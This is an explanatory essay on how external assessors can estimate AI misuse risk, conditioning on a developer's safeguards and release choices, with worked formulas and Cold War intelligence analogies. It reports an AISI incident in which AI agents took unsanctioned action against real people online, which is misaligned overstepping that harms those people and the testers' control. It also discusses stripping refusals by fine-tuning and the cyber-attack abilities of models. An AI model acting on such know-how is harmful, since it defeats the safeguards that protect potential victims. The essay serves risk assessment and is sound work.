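# How external assessors should model a developer's safeguards and release choices when estimating AI misuse risk

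## What an external risk estimate contains, and where the developer's choices enter it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, mostly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what makes them useful also makes them open to misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help an intruder as readily as a defender, and a model that can troubleshoot a laboratory experiment may do so whatever the experiment is for. Developers test their own models for misuse risk, and since 2023 a growing number of outside organizations have done so too. An external assessor is any person, nonprofit, government institute or firm, other than the developer, that estimates a model's risks.

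How much harm people could do with a model depends partly on how the developer releases and safeguards it. A criminal can do far less with a model protected by filters, monitoring and identity checks than with the same model downloaded to his own computer. The developer often makes these choices after the assessor has finished work.

### Who the assessors are and what they hand over

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by the count of Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models know and can do in biology, and the firm Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Apollo Research looks for scheming. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that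 its developers did not intend. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), another nonprofit, now describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo and METR therefore mostly study what a model might do without being asked, and their results are relevant to misuse mainly as evidence of what the model can do.

Governments have set up their own assessors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It also announces agreements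 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluations so far have taken place before deployment, on checkpoints (saved versions of a model from its development) that assessors reach through an API, the interface software uses to query a model. The paper recommends that assessors also work inside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute has argued for testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed in 2025, calls for a new round when the model is updated, when it gains a new tool such as web search, or when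 outsiders find a new way around the safeguards.

The developer decides when testing happens and how long it lasts. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, says developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths they think most likely to yield a useful signal. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four, according to a SecureBio disclosure reported by NPR. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says 20 business days or more are often necessary. NPR reports that no statute requires outside evaluation or sets how extensive it should be, though Charnock and colleagues point to two partial exceptions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the developers who sign it to independent external evaluation, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor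 every year. However, the Illinois audit covers the company's compliance, and an auditor could complete it without testing a model.

External assessors usually deliver a report. A typical example is SecureBio's report on two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Over about a week in April 2026, SecureBio's staff ran written tests of biological knowledge and longer tasks in which the model used software tools, and compared the scores with those of other models and human experts. Three specialists also spent some 22 hours in open conversation with the checkpoints. The overall conclusion is a qualitative judgement that the model's potential to help expert actors plan remains a serious biosecurity consideration. The UK institute warned that evaluation science was too young for such work to certify a system as safe. To estimate how much harm to expect, a reader has to combine these scores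 and judgements with several further quantities.

### The configuration behind a result

Safeguards are the measures that stop or catch misuse of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban, and human reviewers report the worst cases to the police. The developer also pays people who find ways around these safeguards, and fixes the weaknesses they report. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the security of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

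In the release decision, the developer chooses who gets the model, in what form and with which safeguards. These choices and the model version make up a configuration, and a risk estimate applies only to the stated configuration. The estimate does not carry over to the same model with a filter removed, or to an updated model behind the same filter.

Assessors also ask for a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones and will never sell. The AI Security Institute considers access to one essential, along with the ability to switch the other safeguards on and off. A safeguarded model may score poorly because it couldn't do the task or because it refused. Testing the helpful-only model rules out refusal as the cause, but the score applies to a version that no customer can use, so the assessor needs both scores. NIST says that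 developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. SecureBio also requests such versions and discloses which configurations it received.

The GPT-5.5 report describes an intermediate case, in which OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the test but the checkpoints still had their trained refusals. Because the filter was off, SecureBio could draw no clear conclusion about how accurately the deployed model would refuse. The trained refusals also made the capability results on protein-design tasks hard to interpret, because the model declined so many of those tasks.

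### The basic formula

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with the model than without it. "Without it" means with whatever the person would otherwise have used, such as a search engine, a textbook or another AI model. The basic estimate of extra harm multiplies uplift by two other quantities:

extra harm = number of people who try × rise in their chance of success × harm per success

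or, in symbols,

H = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of people who try in a year, p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success without and with the model, and D is the average harm that a success causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year attempt some kind of fraud, that 1% of them succeed unaided and 3% would succeed with a helpful-only model, and that each success costs its victims $10 million. The extra harm is 100 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $20 million a year.

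Clymer and colleagues work with a finer version, in which the chance of success depends on how long a person keeps at it. They write the risk under any configuration as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, p(t) the chance of success after an investment of time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to invest. The integral is just the average chance of success over patient and impatient people alike. Extra harm is then R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model at all. (Their printed equation for the no-model case carries the success curve of the unsafeguarded model, apparently a misprint, since they define a separate curve for people who have no AI assistant.)

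Both versions hold the number of attempts fixed, a strong assumption that Clymer and colleagues state openly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattack in which AI can change four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per attack. They extend the term "uplift" to cover more attacks ("volume uplift") and the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims ("target uplift"), as well as a higher chance of success ("efficacy uplift"). None of the four factors dominated across their models. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, so this is weak evidence about the size of each effect, but it is a good reason not to treat N and D as constants.

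If the number of people who try rises from N₀ to N₁ because the model exists, and harm per success stays the same, the formula becomes

H = D × [N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁]

The first part applies the old formula to people who would have tried anyway. The second part counts newcomers at their full chance of success, p₁, because they would not have tried without the model.

### Which terms the developer can change

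Safeguards mainly affect p₁. They change who gets through, since some people give up, and anyone who must spend weeks getting past the filters has less time left for the crime. Access mainly affects N₁, since a free public chatbot reaches people whom a product for vetted companies does not. Identity checks and bans affect both terms. Releasing the weights changes both at once. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to downloaded copies. The trained refusals remain in those copies, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them with further training. The developer cannot recall the copies. Theft of the weights has much the same effect for the thief and anyone who gets a copy from him.

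The invented fraud example shows how much the estimate depends on the developer's choices. Suppose safeguards cut the chance of success from 3% to 1.5%, and wide availability leads 50 more people a year to try.

| Configuration | People who try | Chance of success | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 1% | none |
| Safeguards on, no newcomers | 100 | 1.5% | $5 million |
| Safeguards on, open to the public | 150 | 1.5% | $12.5 million |
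| Weights released, safeguards gone | 150 | 3% | $35 million |

The model's abilities are the same in the last three rows, but the extra harm differs by a factor of seven. Murray and colleagues point out more generally that a measure of capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Harm per success depends less on the developer and more on the victims' defences, although a model that lets attackers reach richer targets also increases harm per success.

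### The developer as object, source, reader and next mover

The developer has an interest in the result of an external misuse risk estimate. Its safeguards and release decision are part of what the assessor is estimating, since they determine p₁ and much of N₁. The developer also supplies most of the evidence, including the checkpoint, the documentation and the days in which to test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that all three are typically limited for external evaluators. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that the company often defines the scope of the testing as well.

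SecureBio points out that nothing ensures the developer will act on the result. Whatever the developer does next can make the estimate wrong. If the assessor reports a high risk and the developer responds with stronger filters, the harm does not occur and the warning looks like a false alarm. If the assessor reports a low risk, the developer may open the model to more people, and the estimate then no longer describes the product on sale. This need not involve bad faith, because ordinary product work can also make an estimate wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, finds that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access for a new risk assessment.

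A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some threshold. The one by Clymer and colleagues takes the standpoint of a hypothetical developer. Nearly all of its detail supports the claim that risk will stay low if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. Its support for the separate claim that the safeguards will remain in place is the developer's own procedural commitments, plus the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. A developer can reasonably argue this way because it is promising something within its power. An external assessor who makes the same claim is predicting someone else's conduct, and needs evidence about that conduct that no test of the model provides.

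### Developers and would-be misusers

The estimate depends on decisions by two groups, the developer and would-be misusers, and the evidence about each is different. The developer decides which safeguards to use, who gets access and whether to release the weights. Would-be misusers decide whether to try at all, which model to use, how long to persist and whom to attack. They may change any of these decisions when a developer releases a new model or tightens a filter.

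Misusers are numerous and mostly hidden. An assessor cannot interview them, but can sometimes estimate rates for them as a population, as Murray and colleagues do when they draw baseline figures from records of past attacks. The developer is a single organisation that publishes its policies and will answer at least some questions. But it makes each release decision only once, so the assessor has no frequency of past cases from which to calculate the probability that it will, for example, remove a particular filter next spring. Weight theft depends on both parties, since a thief has to choose the target and the developer has to have left the weights reachable. If the assessor combines all of this into one overall probability, readers cannot tell which party would have to act differently for the risk to change.

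The assessor's first task is therefore to decide what kind of statement to make. When a threat depends on somebody's decision, intelligence analysts often make their assessments conditional on that decision. The assessor then measures what a misuser could do with the helpful-only model, without safeguards, and how far the safeguards reduce it. Next, the assessor can vary the release decision and then model how attackers respond to what they find. The last step is to combine the parts into an estimate that readers can use. At every stage, it matters who pays the assessor and whether the assessor works inside the developer's offices.

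## How intelligence analysts estimate threats that depend on a decision

Intelligence analysts separate an opponent's capability, which is what he could do with the weapons, people and money he has, from his intent, which is what he means to do with them. Analysts can often count or photograph a capability, but they mostly have to infer intent. An opponent can also change his mind much faster than he can build an army.

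An estimate needs to cover both capabilities and intentions. On 19 June 1950, six days before North Korea invaded the South, the CIA issued a paper on the North's capabilities that credited it with the strength to capture Seoul. The former CIA officer Harold Ford recounts in *Estimative Intelligence* (1993) that a handful of junior analysts wanted the paper to carry a serious warning of invasion, but the agency left out North Korea's intentions.

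In 2002, US analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild his weapons programmes, and this distorted their assessment of Iraq's capability. Most of the agencies concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium. Two agencies thought the tubes were more likely for conventional rockets, and they were right. Wald (2006), a member of the presidential commission that investigated the failure, says in *Analysts and Policymakers* that the analysts in effect demanded proof that Saddam had no such weapons, when they should have demanded proof that he had them.

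### Unknown facts and unmade decisions

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office from 1952 to 1967, drew another distinction in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), between things that somebody knows but the analyst doesn't and things that nobody knows. A Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison bombers his country had, while the CIA could only estimate the number. But the Soviet leaders might not have decided how many bombers of a newer type they wanted in five years, or they might decide and later change their minds. To illustrate the second kind, Kent suggested asking almost anyone about his holiday plans for 1965, writing down the answer, and asking him again a year later.

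Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the National Intelligence Council, popularized the distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that a spy or a satellite might find, while a mystery has no answer yet because it depends on choices and events still to come. Joseph Nye, who chaired the council in the 1990s, made a similar distinction between secrets and mysteries. He argued that an estimate about a mystery should help officials think through several possible futures instead of predicting one.

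A mystery becomes a puzzle once the decision-maker decides. Outsiders may not notice and may keep treating the question as one about the future, as US analysts did in the autumn of 1962.

### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

National Intelligence Estimates are the US intelligence agencies' most formal assessments, drafted jointly for the president and other senior officials. In 1962, before the missile crisis, the agencies issued four on Cuba and the Caribbean, and in all four they discounted the danger of a Soviet offensive base. Amy Zegart's essay for the Hoover Institution (2012) describes how they kept that conclusion even as the facts changed. Between mid-July and early September, about 70 ships brought Soviet weapons and construction equipment to the island, three to four times the total for the first half of the year.

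The agencies completed the fourth estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), on 19 September. The analysts judged that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to deter an American attempt to overthrow Castro. The weapons arriving were improving Cuba's air and coastal defences. Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles if it thought this would not provoke an American military response.

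The analysts also wrote that the Soviet Union could gain considerable military advantage from putting medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles or a submarine base in Cuba. They thought the submarine base more likely, but judged that either step would be incompatible with Soviet practice and with Soviet policy as they understood it. According to the Hoover Institution essay, they reasoned that the Soviets had never put such weapons even in their satellite countries, that command and control would be difficult, and that a missile force would need conspicuously more Soviet personnel than the 4,000 they believed were in Cuba. Moscow would also "almost certainly" know that the move would provoke a dangerous American reaction.

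Khrushchev had decided between May and June to send missiles to Cuba. They began to arrive in early September, and an American U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October. The medium-range missiles had been on the island for five weeks by then, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*.

### Kent's defence and his critics

Kent admitted that his office had reached the wrong conclusion, but he denied that it had worked badly. The CIA's inspector general later found that, out of more than a thousand items of information, eight reports from observers on the ground pointed to offensive missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have "stopped the clock", but that those had not arrived by 19 September. The record supports him on the timing. According to *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022), the CIA circulated the first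 credible report of possible missiles on 21 September.

Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts inferred that Moscow must know the American public was angry about Cuba. Kent held that such reasoning works well as long as the other side's leader is sane, well informed, unable to decide on a whim and aware of his country's interests. It fails when the leader behaves abnormally, and Kent thought no method could predict when an enemy was about to make a "dramatically wrong decision". He also rejected two easy alternatives. Saying only that the Soviets might do this or that gives a planner nothing to work with, and always predicting the worst will either lose the analyst his audience or frighten it into a bad decision.

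Kent's critics reply that he blamed Khrushchev for the analysts' own assumptions. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, published in the CIA's own journal, finds no sign that anyone tested the belief that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. The analysts had assumed that Khrushchev would weigh risks as a Western official would, but he calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. The historian Raymond Garthoff blames "a lack of estimative empathy", saying the analysts did not appreciate how strongly defence and deterrence motivated the Soviet deployment. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence and Kent's superior, had reached the right answer at the time, telling a National Security Council group on 10 August that he expected the Soviets to take the risk.

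Kent's argument is also weaker than it looks because Khrushchev had made his decision by September, so the analysts could not be excused on the grounds that he was still undecided. The question had become a puzzle, but they were still answering it from their general knowledge of Soviet character. They had said that a large number of Soviet troops would reveal a missile base, but they could not see how many troops were there. The Soviet force in Cuba numbered 41,900, about ten times their estimate, and US intelligence did not learn the full number for 25 years.

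In September 1962, analysts could reasonably think that the Soviets were unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. Their estimate served its readers badly mainly because it gave them so little to use if the missiles did arrive. The Hoover Institution essay criticizes the analysts for not urging anyone to look out for missiles and for not specifying, apart from troop numbers, what would change their minds about Khrushchev's intentions.

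### Iran: the time to a weapon and the decision to build one

US intelligence agencies handle a similar problem differently in their estimates on Iran. In December 2007 they published the main judgements of an estimate of Iran's nuclear intentions and capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a guide for members of Congress, quotes two of these judgements. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option of developing a weapon.

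The agencies also judged with moderate confidence that Iran, if it went ahead, would probably be technically able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon some time between 2010 and 2015. They said they could not judge confidently whether its leaders would keep the halt in place. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, likewise told Congress in 2012 that Iran had the capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, but that he did not know whether it would decide to.

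The estimate of time rests on centrifuges, uranium stocks and engineering, which inspectors can partly check, while the judgement about the decision depends on politics in Tehran. If Iran's leaders had changed their minds in 2008, the agencies would have had to revise that judgement but not the estimate of time. Other governments could also use the estimate of time to judge roughly how much notice they might get, even if they disagreed about Iran's intentions.

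The two parts are not fully independent. A government can shorten the time to a weapon by enriching more uranium while putting off the decision, and analysts have to assume how hard it would try once it had decided. But readers can see and question these assumptions, which they couldn't do if the analysts said only that an Iranian bomb is unlikely.

### Leaving out one's own government

A foreign government's decisions often depend on what the United States does, yet National Intelligence Estimates mostly leave out American plans. They are not net assessments, which compare both sides' capabilities and plans. The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons. Detailed treatment of US plans is traditionally outside the role of intelligence agencies. Other departments are reluctant to share sensitive plans with the many analysts who work on an estimate. And some plans depend on future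 steps, such as legislation, that analysts could not predict accurately.

This can leave an estimate badly wrong. In late 1990 US intelligence assessments (though not a National Intelligence Estimate) predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against authorising the war, largely because of these predictions. The ground war ended within days, with relatively few American casualties. A former staff member of the Senate's intelligence committee complained that the committee had never received information about America's own forces, known as "blue team" information. Nobody had told it, for example, that the plan included stealth aircraft.

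Analysts partly get round the restriction by estimating what would happen if the president adopted a given policy, which they can do without knowing whether he will. On 19 October 1962, five days after the U-2 flight, the CIA issued an estimate titled *Soviet Reactions to Certain US Courses of Action on Cuba*. In 2002, the leaders of the Senate's intelligence committee asked for a similar estimate of how Saddam Hussein would probably respond to an American campaign to remove him.

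The method also leaves the choice of policy to policymakers. Davis, in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, a guide from the CIA's school for analysts, considers it proper for analysts to set out plausible courses of action with their costs and benefits, provided that policymakers choose among them. But the method works only if somebody describes policy X in enough detail. An estimate of what would happen "if the United States attacks" would still have misled the senators unless it mentioned the stealth aircraft.

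### Likelihood and confidence

An analyst who forecasts a decision should report how probable it is and how good the evidence for that probability is. Intelligence analysts call the probability the likelihood, and the quality of the evidence determines their confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, warn that analysts sometimes conflate the two. In the published Iran judgements, for example, "moderate-to-high confidence" that Iran was keeping its options open could mean that the agencies thought this was about 75% likely, or that they thought it was nearly certain based on fairly good sources.

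The difference affects what a reader should do next. Suppose an assessor estimates a 10% chance that a developer will release a model's weights within a year. If the estimate is based on a published release policy that the developer has followed for several earlier models, further enquiry will probably not change it much. If the assessor is guessing from press interviews, one conversation with the right executive might change it to 2% or 60%. A regulator who has only the guess should try to arrange that conversation before acting on the estimate.

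Words such as "unlikely" cause further trouble. According to Davis, analysts usually mean by it that the odds are roughly three to one against, and then turn to the next question. A policymaker may think one chance in four well worth pursuing. Had Kent's readers taken "unlikely" to mean one chance in four of nuclear missiles in Cuba, they could hardly have found the estimate reassuring. (Kent himself later recalled the judgement as "highly unlikely", which suggests longer odds.)

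Friedman and Zeckhauser use the term "consequence neglect" for focusing on how probable an outcome is and giving too little attention to how much it would matter. Kent saw the opposite fault, which they call probability neglect, in worst-case estimates. They also show that a common way of scoring analysts makes consequence neglect worse. For example, an analyst in 2012 might think it 60% likely that Syria's president will survive the year. If she simply predicts that he will, and earns a point for being right, her expected score is 0.6. If she instead gives both probabilities honestly and earns whatever probability she put on the actual outcome, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so she scores better on average by sounding certain.

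Other scoring rules avoid this. One sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event the forecaster believes is 60% likely, predicting it with certainty has an expected penalty of 0.4, while stating 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24. An assessor who repeatedly forecasts developers' decisions could be scored this way without being rewarded for false certainty.

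### Warnings that defeat themselves

A forecast is harder to score when it changes what happens. President Kennedy issued public warnings about Soviet missiles in Cuba on 4 and 13 September 1962, when the missiles were already arriving. Suppose the CIA had told him in April that such missiles were a real possibility, and he had issued the warnings then. Khrushchev might have dropped the idea, and anyone who checked the estimate a year later would have called it a false alarm. Smith suggests that if the analysts had examined their assumptions, Washington might have told Moscow explicitly how it felt about Castro, though he thinks it debatable whether this would have changed Khrushchev's mind.

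Putting the warning in conditional form removes much of the difficulty. "If Washington stays silent, the Soviets may send missiles" is not refuted when Washington speaks and no missiles come. But if Washington speaks, nobody can test the warning directly. Similarly, if an assessor publishes estimates for four configurations of a model and the developer adopts one, events can test only the estimate for that configuration. A reviewer could gather the testable estimates from many assessments, but they would not be a fair sample, because developers will presumably avoid the configurations with the most alarming estimates.

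### The developer as client and the misusers as rivals

The developer has more in common with the analysts' own government in these cases than with the foreign one, although the assessor does not control its choices. It reads the estimate and then decides what to do, as Kennedy did. Would-be misusers resemble the Soviet leaders, because they hide their plans and change them when they see what the other side has done. An assessor needs to estimate both their capability and their intent, and mathematical models of adaptive attackers can help predict how they will respond.

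The Cold War division of labour applies only partly to AI misuse, however. A test of the helpful-only model leaves out the developer's safeguards, much as a National Intelligence Estimate leaves out American forces. But misuse risk after release depends on both attackers and safeguards, so an estimate of it is a net assessment, and an assessor who ignored the safeguards would repeat the mistake of 1990.

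Unlike Kent, an assessor can also ask the developer what it has decided. Whether the developer has already decided to let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) is a puzzle that a truthful answer solves. But even the chief executive may not know whether the developer will allow fine-tuning in eighteen months, and for mysteries of this kind a commitment is more useful than a prediction. A developer can promise in writing to keep a filter in place, or to tell the assessor before removing it. The developer could still withdraw or break that promise, but the assessor can write it into the estimate as a definite condition and later check whether it was kept.

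The comparison with one's own government fails in one important respect, which is how much the readers know. An intelligence agency can leave US plans out of a paper for the president because the president knows them. An external assessor often also writes for regulators, legislators and the public, who neither make the developer's choices nor know its plans. These readers are like the senators in January 1991, who had to vote on a war without knowing how their own side would fight it. An assessor who covers each possible configuration without saying which is likely would leave them to guess.

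### Conditional estimates with a separate forecast

An assessor should therefore estimate the risk conditional on each configuration that the developer might plausibly choose, and separately forecast which one it will choose. The forecast should cover a definite period, give a likelihood and the evidence for it, and name signs that would change the forecast. The Cuban troop count shows why these should be signs that the assessor will be able to see.

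Readers who want one figure can combine the parts into a weighted estimate:

weighted estimate = Σ P(c) × H(c)

Here c is a configuration, P(c) is the probability that the developer will choose it, H(c) is the expected extra harm if it does, and Σ is the sum over all configurations. The assessor estimates H(c) from tests of the model and the safeguards and from what they know about misusers, and P(c) from the developer's policies, promises and past conduct. When the developer announces its choice, the probability of that configuration rises to nearly 1 and the others fall towards 0, but the assessor does not have to redo the tests.

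H(c) needs careful estimation because the developer's choice can reveal information about the model. Suppose the developer will release the weights only if its private test results are reassuring. An outsider who learns of a release then has some reason to think the model is less dangerous than they had supposed. An assessor advising the developer on whether to release should not count that reassurance in advance. They should ask what would happen if the developer released this model, given everything known about it today. When calculating the weighted estimate for the public, the assessor may account for what a release would reveal, but should say so.

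One objection to conditional estimates is that readers want a single number. Kent thought a list of possibilities was of little use to a planner, and Smith finds that the intelligence system of 1962 pressed analysts to "make a call". A regulator who must decide this month whether to demand stronger safeguards needs an overall view of the risk. If the assessor does not supply one, the regulator will form one with less knowledge of the developer. Conditional estimates also let a timid assessor avoid responsibility by blaming any bad result on a condition that did not hold.

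Public versions of estimates also tend to leave out conditions. According to Wald, the classified 2002 estimate on Iraq contained forty caveats, and the public version omitted fifteen of them. The Congressional Research Service observes that published summaries lose some of the nuances of the classified judgements. If an assessor writes that a model poses little risk while its filters stay on, a press release may omit the condition about filters.

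These reasons support publishing a single figure and keeping the list of configurations short, but they don't justify leaving out the conditional estimates. A developer deciding whether to release the weights cannot use an estimate that the assessor has already discounted for the chance that it won't release them. A weighted estimate also lets the developer lower its estimated risk by sounding cautious. If the assessor believes the developer, P(c) falls for the riskier configurations and so does the total, even though neither the model nor its safeguards have become safer. Publishing the conditional estimates beside the total lets readers see how much of the reassurance depends on trusting what the developer says.

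Senior US policymakers have also become more willing to accept several answers. Smith reports that since at least the mid-1990s they have increasingly required analysts to set out plausible scenarios, including improbable ones with grave consequences. Careless summaries may drop the conditions attached to each figure, so the assessor can state each condition in the same sentence as its figure and ask the developer to agree, before testing starts, to quote the two together.

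## Measuring what the model can do without safeguards

An assessor preparing conditional estimates can start by estimating how much a capable misuser could do if no safeguard worked, so that the model never refused and no filter or human reviewer intervened. This gives p₁, the chance of success with the model, for stolen or openly released weights. It is also an upper limit on p₁ for every safeguarded configuration of the same model, since safeguards can lower p₁ but should not raise it. If that limit is low, the estimate depends little on what the developer does next.

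Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, call this a pre-mitigation evaluation. They point out that it can only approximate the worst case, because testers cannot be sure they have seen everything a model can do. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation. Before starting, the assessor has to decide which checkpoint to test, whether it refuses harmful requests, whether the filters are on, what tools and computing power it gets, and whether to train it further.

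### Checkpoint, refusals and filters

A product name does not identify a model precisely enough. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

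Ten attempts is such a small sample that, even if the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour would appear about 18% of the time. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which makes a real improvement more likely. An assessor who had only the earlier checkpoint would have reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

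Refusals can hide most of what a checkpoint can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Human experts score about 20% on a set of long written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and to be better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

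Refusals matter less in other fields. The same model never refused on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's o3, a stronger model available only through the company's servers, refused 0.7% of the time. Wallace and colleagues therefore used the ordinary version of o3 for the cybersecurity comparison. An assessor without a helpful-only model may still learn something from the public version in a field where it seldom refuses, as long as they count refusals separately from failures.

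Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals, and the developer has to make one. An assessor may not be able to tell from the developer's label whether that version still refuses requests. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without reporting how often they refused. They also found that Meta had described some models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests. Bowen and colleagues propose that a pre-mitigation model should, at minimum, comply with every request it is able to carry out. The assessor can check this by measuring the refusal rate.

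In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, AISI had the developers' classifiers switched off and gave the models open internet access, because a human attacker would have that access too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the public cannot get the models in this form. AISI wrote the report because, in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations online. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access in such tests. Tighter limits make the tests safer, but may leave out some of what a real attacker could do.

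AISI's April post on Mythos Preview does not say whether any filters were on. Any that were on cannot have blocked everything, since the model carried out whole attacks when told to, but they may have lowered its success rate.

### Tools and computing budget

An agent's score depends on how long the tester lets it work. Testers measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. They also choose a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and helps it keep track of a long task.

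AISI estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task in a suite of small cybersecurity tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI states that the result applies only to similar tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It set the limit low so that it could compare models over several years, and says this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure.

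Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests across seven benchmarks, larger computing budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, and newer models gained the most. A low limit that stays the same from year to year will therefore tend to understate both what models can do and how much they have improved.

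AISI's simulation The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. There are no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI concludes from this that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access to them. AISI does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended network.

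Even carefully described results can be hard to compare. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. AISI's April post gives Mythos Preview a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 68.6% for the same model in a later round of testing. Differences of this size may come from a changed task list or from chance, but a reader who doesn't have the task list and the number of runs might mistake them for a change in the model.

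The assessor also has to decide how many attempts to assume a misuser gets. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program can fail as often as they like, but someone attacking a live network may be caught after the first failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage this offline, but so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden.

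### Who could fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and it can also make the model better at a particular task. Removing refusals is fairly easy, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Improving a model's skill takes suitable training data, more computing power and people who know how to use both. Who can do either kind of fine-tuning depends on the form of access they have to the model.

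| Form of access | What a misuser can change | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Prompts and tools, but not the weights | Anyone with an account |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | The weights, through training that the developer may screen | Customers who can prepare training data and get it past any screening |
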